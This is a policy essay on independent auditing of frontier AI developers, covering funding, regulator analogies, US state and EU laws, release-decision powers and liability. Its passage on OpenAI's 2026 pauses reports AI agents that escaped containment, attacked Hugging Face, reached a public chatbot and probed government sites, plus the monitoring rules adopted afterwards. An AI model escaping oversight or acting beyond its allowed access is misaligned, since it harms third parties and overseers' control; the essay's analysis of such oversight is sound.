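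The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. It also depended on measuring the same chimney twice. A second team could repeat a jailbreak test or check the dates in a developer's records, but it couldn't remeasure the chance that a model will try to escape human control. The Gujarat method would therefore probably work better for the factual parts of an AI audit than for the overall verdict.

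With a levy, every developer pays into a fund and somebody else decides how to spend it. A charge of 0.1% on $100 billion of sales would raise $100 million a year, ten times the budget of the US government's testing centre. Brundage and colleagues also see promise in having insurers pay for audits, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Two of those colleagues work for a company that underwrites AI risks. But an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, so a disaster that costs a hundred times the limit is no worse for the insurer than one that just reaches it.

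Philanthropy lets an assessor work without relying on fees, but it doesn't grow automatically when developers release more models. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and all specialised organisations, including government institutes, had only a few hundred in total. Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Some may own shares in an AI company or hold firm views about how dangerous AI is, so assessors should disclose who funds them.

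Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a single funding model, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to developers paying assessors directly. Two of the year's biggest developments, Anthropic's partnership with Accenture and California's law, still let the developer pay its assessor.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' employees check on its behalf that a new aircraft meets the rules. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 by November 2016.

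Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made it much more powerful, letting it move the tail stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Key FAA officials did not know about this change. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after faulty sensor readings set off the software, killing 346 people.

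In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of responding employees who did work on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2020 Congress tightened the system and gave the FAA a say in which employees could do this work.

One lesson for AI is that a public body can't supervise delegated work if it has too few experts of its own. A government that relied on private AI auditors would still need people who could redo a sample of the tests. Another lesson is that an assessment provides little evidence about a product that the company later changes. This problem may be worse for AI than for aircraft because developers change their models so often.

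The comparison also fails because the people who checked the 737 MAX worked for Boeing, which makes them more like a developer's internal safety team than like METR's staff at Anthropic. The FAA could also refuse to certify the plane, and it had decades of accepted tests to rely on. Better delegation can't give an AI evaluator that authority or those tests.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

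Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron for 16 years. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. One of them noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained about a partner who had objected to its accounting, Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt that December, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by a total of nearly $600 million over several years.

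Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which was over $8 billion. Its fees were therefore far below a limit of 10% or 15% on income from one client. But the money mattered much more to the Houston office and the partners who handled the account. Similarly, an AI developer might be a tiny client for a large firm such as Accenture and still decide the careers of the people who work on its audit.

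Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of each company's independent directors now chooses the auditor, which can't sell that company most kinds of consulting. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The board gets its money mainly from a levy on listed companies.

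The inspectors still found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A serious deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. These rates overstate the problem somewhat, because the board deliberately picks many riskier audits, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But they show that inspection was still needed after two decades of rules.

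Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body whose standards the government approves and which can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accounting has detailed rules that inspectors can apply, but there is no agreement on how much evidence is enough to conclude that a model is not misaligned. An AI inspectorate could start with simpler questions, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported, kept its records and disclosed its other business with the developer. The ban on consulting would be easy to copy, and a firm that helped design a developer's safeguards shouldn't judge them.

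### Drug companies' fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992, when it had too few reviewers and companies were waiting years for decisions. In the 2025 fiscal year, an application with clinical data cost about $4.3 million. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Industry fees now pay for roughly two thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

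In return, the FDA promises to review most standard applications within about ten months and most priority applications within about six. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. That difference is too small to prove much about the fees' effect on safety.

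The deadlines may have harmed drug safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed their data. The FDA also negotiates the fee terms with the industry every five years, which gives companies a regular chance to influence its priorities.

An assessor can take an industry's money and still be able to rule against it, but the conditions attached to the money need as much attention as the amount. If AI companies paid a levy in return for a verdict within 30 days, the deadline could put assessors under pressure exactly when they found something worrying.

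An AI levy would differ from the FDA's fees on drug companies in two ways. Many companies pay the FDA, while a handful of developers would pay most of an AI levy, so one of them could do more damage by threatening to leave or sue. Drug companies accepted the fees because they can't sell a drug without approval and wanted faster decisions. An AI developer can usually release a model without approval, so a levy would probably have to be required by law.

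### When the assessor works for a government

A government evaluator doesn't need money from developers, but it depends on the support of its own government. The US testing centre, now called CAISI, gets $10 million a year. ABC News puts that at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which is consistent with the £66 million a year that Brundage and colleagues give. Buying the credits for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident would have taken 4% of CAISI's annual budget, before paying any staff.

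The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has run both organisations since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is helpful, but it is a little uncomfortable when a company lobbies for the budget of an evaluator that tests it.

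Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried by ABC News, 8 November). A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

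Critics worry that the White House could change or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official explained the move to The Information, saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

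Both readings could be right, because an evaluator close to the White House could more easily get a dangerous release stopped, but the White House could also more easily block a report it found inconvenient. The evidence so far somewhat favours the critics. The centre has lost two directors and stopped publishing reports, and the extra money is still only hoped for. It would be a good sign of independence if the centre started publishing again and some of the results were bad for American companies.

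The British institute deserves the same scrutiny. It has more money and publishes more about its methods and findings, but it belongs to a government department that also promotes the technology industry. A government that wanted an AI company to invest in Britain might not want its institute to confront that company. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that cuts in public spending could turn a national institute into a "single point of failure". Even a country with a good institute therefore has reason to have other capable assessors.

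### Finding enough people who can do the work

Bramwell's column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the profession the Illinois law relies on does not exist. That is a slight exaggeration, since METR and others already do some of this work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the wider field of AI assurance more mildly, as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

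Thurnherr and colleagues propose that governments help build a market of assessors and then, over time, mostly oversee it. Some of their measures would make it cheaper for assessors to start, such as publishing free tools, as UK AISI did with Inspect, and giving researchers grants and computing power. The European think tank interface similarly wants the EU and its member states to fund assessors through grants and competitions. But an assessor that needs its grant renewed may be as reluctant to criticise a ministry as another is to criticise a developer it depends on. Having several funders would reduce this dependence.

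A public body could make assessors less dependent on developers by brokering access to models on their behalf. A small non-profit would then not have to bargain alone with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The public body would also see the contracts, so it could notice if nobody was examining an important risk. But a broker can also keep assessors out, as when the White House asked developers in September to make UK AISI wait for access.

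Accreditation is meant to help customers and governments recognise a competent assessor. Thurnherr and colleagues prefer to make it an endorsement rather than a permit, so unaccredited researchers could keep working. The accrediting body would review an assessor's internal governance and check that it follows certain standards. Brundage and colleagues would add tiers and specialities, which makes sense because a team that is excellent at cybersecurity may know nothing about biological viruses. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer. Because many of the best experts have worked for AI companies and still hold shares, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting these experts do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

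These measures would take years to produce many new assessors. For national security work, the Federation of American Scientists makes a quicker proposal to have existing federally funded research centres check the NSA's double role. One of its candidates is a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. But the contracts that keep these centres independent of developers also restrict their outside work, so they probably couldn't do the yearly audits that Illinois will require.

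### Private verifiers with a state licence

Several American bills combine private assessors with public oversight. Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted this model in several states, describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets outcome-based safety standards, licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and developers join voluntarily in exchange for a trusted label and more legal certainty.

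Competition could make verifiers cheaper and more inventive, but also lenient, because developers choose which one to hire. A state could counter this by rechecking some of the verifiers' work and withdrawing licences, but it would need its own experts, as the FAA did.

California has gone furthest. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the state's bill, SB 813, stalled in 2025. That version offered certified companies some protection from liability. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker version on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 takes effect in January, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

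*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can apply to become verifiers and how they can lose that status. The agency must consider their technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. Verifiers may accept market-rate pay from those companies, but each year they must report changes in their funding that could affect their independence. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. According to CalMatters' summary, AB 1405 would stop auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it and would protect auditors' employees who blow the whistle.

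The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 in a letter two weeks before Newsom signed it. It called a state scheme premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need outside verification. It also objected that the bill sets few minimum qualifications. Applicants don't need a particular amount of experience, accreditation from a recognised body or independent validation of their methods, yet the state's approval could impress customers and courts.

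The second objection is strong, because a state label that an inexperienced firm could get would be worse than no label. But it is hard to satisfy both objections. If the field is too young for a state scheme, it is also too young for many firms to have a long record, so strict requirements now could leave developers with two or three verifiers to choose from. The agency could begin with provisional approval for narrow kinds of work and inspect the results.

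Other places are further behind. Fathom announced that Connecticut's legislature had passed a bill with a voluntary pilot scheme in May 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered only a study, due on 1 November, of whether to create such a framework and license the verifiers. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would create a licence and an advisory council. According to Fathom (2026), Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July to build a national market of verifiers. It had not become law by early December.

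### Who counts as an auditor under the September accord

The White House accord includes a promise of independent assessments but doesn't specify who is qualified to do them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that this leaves a large loophole, because the accord also doesn't define independence or set out how to handle conflicts of interest. A narrow review by a firm that had helped design a developer's safeguards could fulfil the promise just as a thorough examination would.

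Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit if developers had to hire firms with formal credentials. Her objection is still correct, as anyone can check against the accord, but her remedies need closer scrutiny. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on audit quality. Disclosure and quality checks would apply equally to Schellman and METR, but qualifications borrowed from cybersecurity auditing could favour Schellman, even though METR has more experience of testing whether a model might act against its developer.

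Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and professional auditors have different strengths. Her example is a new joint service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a conventional review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. The companies that signed the accord could hire such mixed teams without waiting for a law. Their December deadline for hiring auditors comes a year before California's criteria for verifiers are due.

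## Deciding on release and answering for harm

Six AI companies have signed an accord promising to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors will be able to criticise a company's safety work, but the reported terms give them no power to stop a release. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 January each company should also have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The companies will write these standards themselves, and an auditor may be hired a month before the standards exist. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the president called the accord "morally binding". The accord also says that it may make sense to turn these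 steps into law later.

At present, the developer usually holds all three powers involved in a release decision: setting the risk threshold, judging whether a model crosses it, and stopping the model if it does.

### How much risk is too much

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model. Regulators can check it easily, even before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to danger. A capability threshold, the kind in most company frameworks, describes something dangerous that a model can do. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size.

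Older industries use risk thresholds routinely. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries with two such limits expect a company whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

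Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as well as that. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers base most decisions on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds mainly to set them. Developers would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a model could cause harm, and then find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards.

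Here is an example with invented numbers. A regulator decides that a new model may add at most a one in 1,000 chance per year of a biological attack with mass casualties. Analysts think that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that a model with a certain skill would raise each group's chance of success from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The model would add a risk of about one in 500, which is above the limit. Safeguards that remove three quarters of this added risk would bring it down to one in 2,000, so the developer could release the model. But if 100 groups attempt an attack each year instead of 20, the added risk would be one in 400 even with the safeguards, which is above the limit.

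Intelligence analysts can improve the estimate of how many groups are trying, and biologists the estimate of how much the model helps. But no expert can work out whether one in 1,000 is acceptable, because that depends on how people weigh a possible attack against new medicines, how much they would pay to reduce the danger, and how cautious they want to be when the estimates are poor. Most of the people who would die in such an attack never agreed to the risk and would get little of the profit. This is the main reason for treating the limit as a public decision, and Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to make it.

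A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a valuable model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. But the limit gives the company a new reason to produce a low estimate, as Koessler and colleagues point out. In the example, a developer that wanted to release the model without safeguards could assume ten groups instead of 20. So making the limit public does little good if only the developer estimates the risk.

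Governments can also set limits badly. For example, the US government's threshold for hacking abilities is classified, so voters cannot know how much risk they are accepting. A public decision would need at least a published description of the limit and a chance for voters to object to it.

### Who should hold each power

Developers set most of the thresholds for acceptable risk. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable, but each could choose its own. Most legislators use compute thresholds to decide which developers have duties, and leave the acceptable level of risk to the developers.

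It would be better for a public body to decide how much risk is acceptable and turn that into capability thresholds with technical help from developers and assessors. An assessor with no stake in the release would judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, using the developer's evidence and some tests of its own.

Stopping a model should be easier than restarting it. A mistaken pause delays the developer by a few weeks, while a developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can never take them back. Either the developer or the public body should therefore be able to stop a model for a short time without the other's consent, and both should have to agree before it continues. A government could use this power to punish a company it dislikes. This is plausible, because President Trump's order to stop federal use of Anthropic's technology came from a dispute about weapons and surveillance.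 Written reasons, a short time limit and a right of appeal to a court would reduce this risk.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its models. In both cases, OpenAI alone decided that there was a problem, how much training to stop and when to resume it.

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on tasks where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

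OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It decided on 7 August that Astra might be at that level. Kahn dates the two-week pause to late July, so the pause was probably well under way by 7 August, and the attack seems to have been the bigger reason for it.

The public learned of the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, though OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and many other jobs were waiting for more secure systems. The announcement named no outside body that had reviewed the decision to restart, but said OpenAI intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

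The new monitoring rules gave staff some of the power to pause work. If the system flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, the teams on call were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is sensible when a model may be attacking somebody. However, the monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about a fifth of the amount used by the work it monitored.

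The agent that reached a public chatbot on 20 September prompted the second pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It decided that before restarting, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system again to look for others.

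OpenAI disclosed the incident five days after it happened. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The wider pause may have been shorter, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to pause more widely to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer involving federal websites. OpenAI had warned the agencies concerned, but Condon does not mention any agency having a say in the pause or its end.

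OpenAI deserves credit for both pauses, which delayed valuable work. But they were a smaller sacrifice than they sound, because the company could still sell finished models while it paused the training of future ones. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days after the second incident.

The restart is the weaker part of the process. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It was presumably confident in August too, but the September incident exposed a gap in the improved controls. An outside team could have tried to break out of the new environment before training resumed, which might have taken a few more days. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, so it will have other chances to try outside testing.

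### What the laws require

The European Union, California, New York and China have all passed rules that affect the release of advanced models, but none fully separates the three powers.

| Rules | In force | Who assesses | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it follows the code | The EU's AI Office | The developer, or the European Commission |
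| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | The developer | The state attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer |
| China's generative AI measures | Since 15 August 2023 | The company offering the service, or an assessor it hires | The Cyberspace Administration and its local offices | The Cyberspace Administration |

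The EU has the strongest powers of the three Western jurisdictions. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks and protect it against theft. It can show that it complies by following the voluntary code of practice or by other means.

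A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must bring in independent outside evaluators unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or that it searched properly and found nobody qualified. It must also define in advance how much risk it will accept and hold the model back if the risk is higher. The developer sets this threshold itself, but it must explain its reasoning to the AI Office in a report normally due by the release date.

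Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act mainly concerned other rules, such as those for AI that helps employers choose staff.

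A developer doesn't need a licence or other approval to release a model, and the AI Office will often see the full report only as the model goes on sale. The Office can withdraw a model, but this achieves little once the weights are public.

California and New York rely mostly on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their laws with Illinois's as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

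SB 53 therefore makes a company's own promises enforceable. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue. The state cannot punish a company for choosing a weak framework, and the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues described bills in New York and Illinois that would have required annual outside audits. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed that June did not require them, but it would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

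Both states define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A leading model could therefore fall outside the law because its developer trained it efficiently. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that policymakers be able to replace a measure altogether instead of just raising or lowering the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

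China is the only one of the four that requires official acceptance before a launch. A company must assess a generative AI service and file it with the authorities if the service is open to the public and could influence public opinion. The national standard for these assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions mainly test for content problems, such as political material the government forbids, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Officials can therefore block a chatbot over its answers about politics. The rules don't cover models that a company only uses internally, even if those models are good at breaking into computers.

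### The proposals of autumn 2026

Three bills in the US Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since its introduction. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, required independent audits, and put heavier duties on larger developers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. An official who wanted to block a model under the revised version would have less basis for the decision, and the developer could more easily argue that it was arbitrary.

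Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations rather than government staff to do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

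This draft moves all three powers to the government. Companies would no longer judge their own products, but one department would set the standard, run the test and issue the order. A separate appeal body or an outside assessor would help if the department made a mistake. Hashim and colleagues see a more immediate problem: most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

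Dario Amodei called for legislation with several similar features in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

Release rules don't cover a company that keeps a model private for a year and uses it to build a better one, and most existing laws would do little to regulate this. A wait of two or three months would give evaluators time to study the model before the company relied on it to build a successor. They would still need to know which results should extend the wait. Otherwise, a developer could wait 90 days and then continue regardless of what the evaluators found.

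Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would change as confidence in safety improved and human capabilities grew. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or how to pass it.

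OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers can calculate it without creating a new test for every dangerous skill. Kaplan replied that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without improving its predictions. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, perplexity is closer to a compute threshold than to a risk threshold. It might help decide which models need a closer look, but it can't show that a model is safe.

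### Capture and delay

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can pay for evaluators and lawyers and withstand a 90-day wait more easily than a start-up can, and they employ many of the people who would advise on the rules.

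Supporters can reply that most of these rules apply only to the largest companies. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and the original FRONTIER Act varied its requirements with a developer's size. A waiting period that applies only to much stronger models would also slow leading companies more than their followers. These points answer the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but leading companies could still write tests that suit their own models. To guard against that, the regulator needs to have its own experts and publish the reasons for its standards.

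The other main objection is that delaying release has downsides. Patients may wait longer for a treatment, and security teams may wait longer for a tool that finds flaws. Condon reports that Trump made the argument about international competition in September, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China.

OpenAI's pauses provide a little evidence about how delays affect a developer. The company lost about two weeks in the summer and at most 11 days in September, and it remained one of the leading developers. Short delays therefore seem manageable, at least for a company near the front. The pauses provide much less evidence about a licensing system in which a shortage of staff could stretch a one-month delay to a year. A law could set a deadline for the regulator and allow one extension with written reasons, though the US drug regulator's experience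 suggests that deadlines can lead to hasty approvals.

Legislating early can lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". For example, a law that required a particular filter could be out of date within a year. A risk threshold would make early legislation somewhat safer, because it limits the harm and leaves developers free to find better safeguards.

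### An illustration: ten days before launch

Suppose a US developer plans to release a model worldwide on 25 January 2027. On 15 January the US testing centre reports that the model can guide a trained biologist through making a known dangerous virus. The testers got past the model's safeguards in four hours. The developer has an agreement with the centre, has signed the European code of practice, and is large enough for every law to apply.

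Under current federal practice, nobody is legally required to act on the test result. The agreement is voluntary, and the June order on testing covers hacking, not biology. The centre can explain the result and offer to retest, but the developer can still launch on the 25th. The White House would probably ask for limits on the release, as it did with GPT-5.6, and the developer would probably agree. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as a formal version of what the administration already does. But under current practice, the developer couldn't know in advance what officials would ask for, or how to satisfy them.

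Under California's SB 53, no state official can forbid the launch, and whether the developer can release the model depends on its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model with this capability and weak safeguards, the developer must fix the safeguards, wait, or risk a penalty. If the framework says only that managers will consider the evidence, they can still release the model after doing so. Either way, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the launch, and it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

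The EU requires more of the developer, which must assess the new evidence and reduce the risk. Under the code, it may not proceed if the risk exceeds the level it has promised to accept. It must also account for the finding in its report to the AI Office. The Commission could order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe, but it would first have to learn about the problem, and American testers don't have to tell it. Ten days is also very little time for an evaluation and a formal decision. The Commission's most realistic options are an urgent request for information before the launch and an order afterwards. The developer could also launch in the United States and delay the European launch.

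If the SAFE AI draft were fully in force, government evaluators would probably have found the capability months earlier, before the company's own staff started using the model. The developer would have to show that the model met the federal standard, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release on the 15th if it did not. If Congress had only just passed the bill, most of these provisions would not take effect for another 18 months. Only the secretary's power to issue an emergency order would apply almost immediately, in time for a launch ten days away.

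In the illustration, a late finding puts a lot of pressure on everyone because the developer may have signed up customers and booked computing capacity, and a repair might take longer than ten days. An agreement requiring the main tests to finish a month before launch would help in all four cases, and no one would need new power to stop a model.

### Should passing a test protect a developer in court?

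A developer whose model causes harm may have to pay for it, even if a regulator allowed the model's release. In the United States, an injured person usually has to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. A good result from an independent assessor would help the company argue that it took reasonable care, but would seldom settle the case.

US law treats drugs and medical devices differently when a government-approved product injures someone. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a company could not face most state injury claims over a device that had gone through the government's full approval process. Officials spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, and the company could not change the approved design without permission. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient keep the damages she had won from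 a drug company, although the government had approved the drug's warning label. The company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval.

AI developers are more like the drug company than like Medtronic. They can usually add a safeguard or restrict access whenever they want, and most outside tests last only days or weeks. The case for giving them the protection Medtronic had is therefore weak.

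An earlier version of California's SB 813 offered developers legal protection. The argument for such protection is that it would encourage them to invite assessors in. Without it, a company might worry that an outside report would mainly serve as evidence for people who later sued.

If a certificate fully protected developers from damage claims, it would weaken their incentive to do more than the test requires. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a new safeguard costing $20 million would halve that chance. Without the certificate, the safeguard saves the developer an expected $50 million in damages, which is more than it costs. With the certificate, it saves the developer nothing. The incentive is imperfect even without a certificate, because a company can't pay damages that exceed everything it owns.

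A limited form of protection would keep more of the incentive. A court could presume that a developer took reasonable care if it passed a demanding assessment, and let the injured person try to prove otherwise. The presumption should cover only the version and the risk that the assessor examined, so passing a test for biological risk would not help a company whose model broke into a hospital's computers. A developer that withheld relevant evidence should lose the presumption.

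The SAFE AI draft would make it easier to sue developers by holding them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit that description well. It would be different if a criminal deliberately used a model to make a weapon, because the harmful action would be the criminal's own.

The EU's new directive on defective products covers software, including AI, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that it was defective, but passing a test doesn't create a presumption that it was safe. Only people can claim compensation under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face would have to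 rely on other law.

### When the assessor was wrong

An assessor can be held responsible for harm, as the case of the French company PIP shows. PIP made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone while the German firm TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it and that testing the implants was never part of TÜV's job. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a certifying firm has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the product, but must act if it sees signs that something is wrong. In 2021 a Paris appeals court ruled that TÜV had been negligent.

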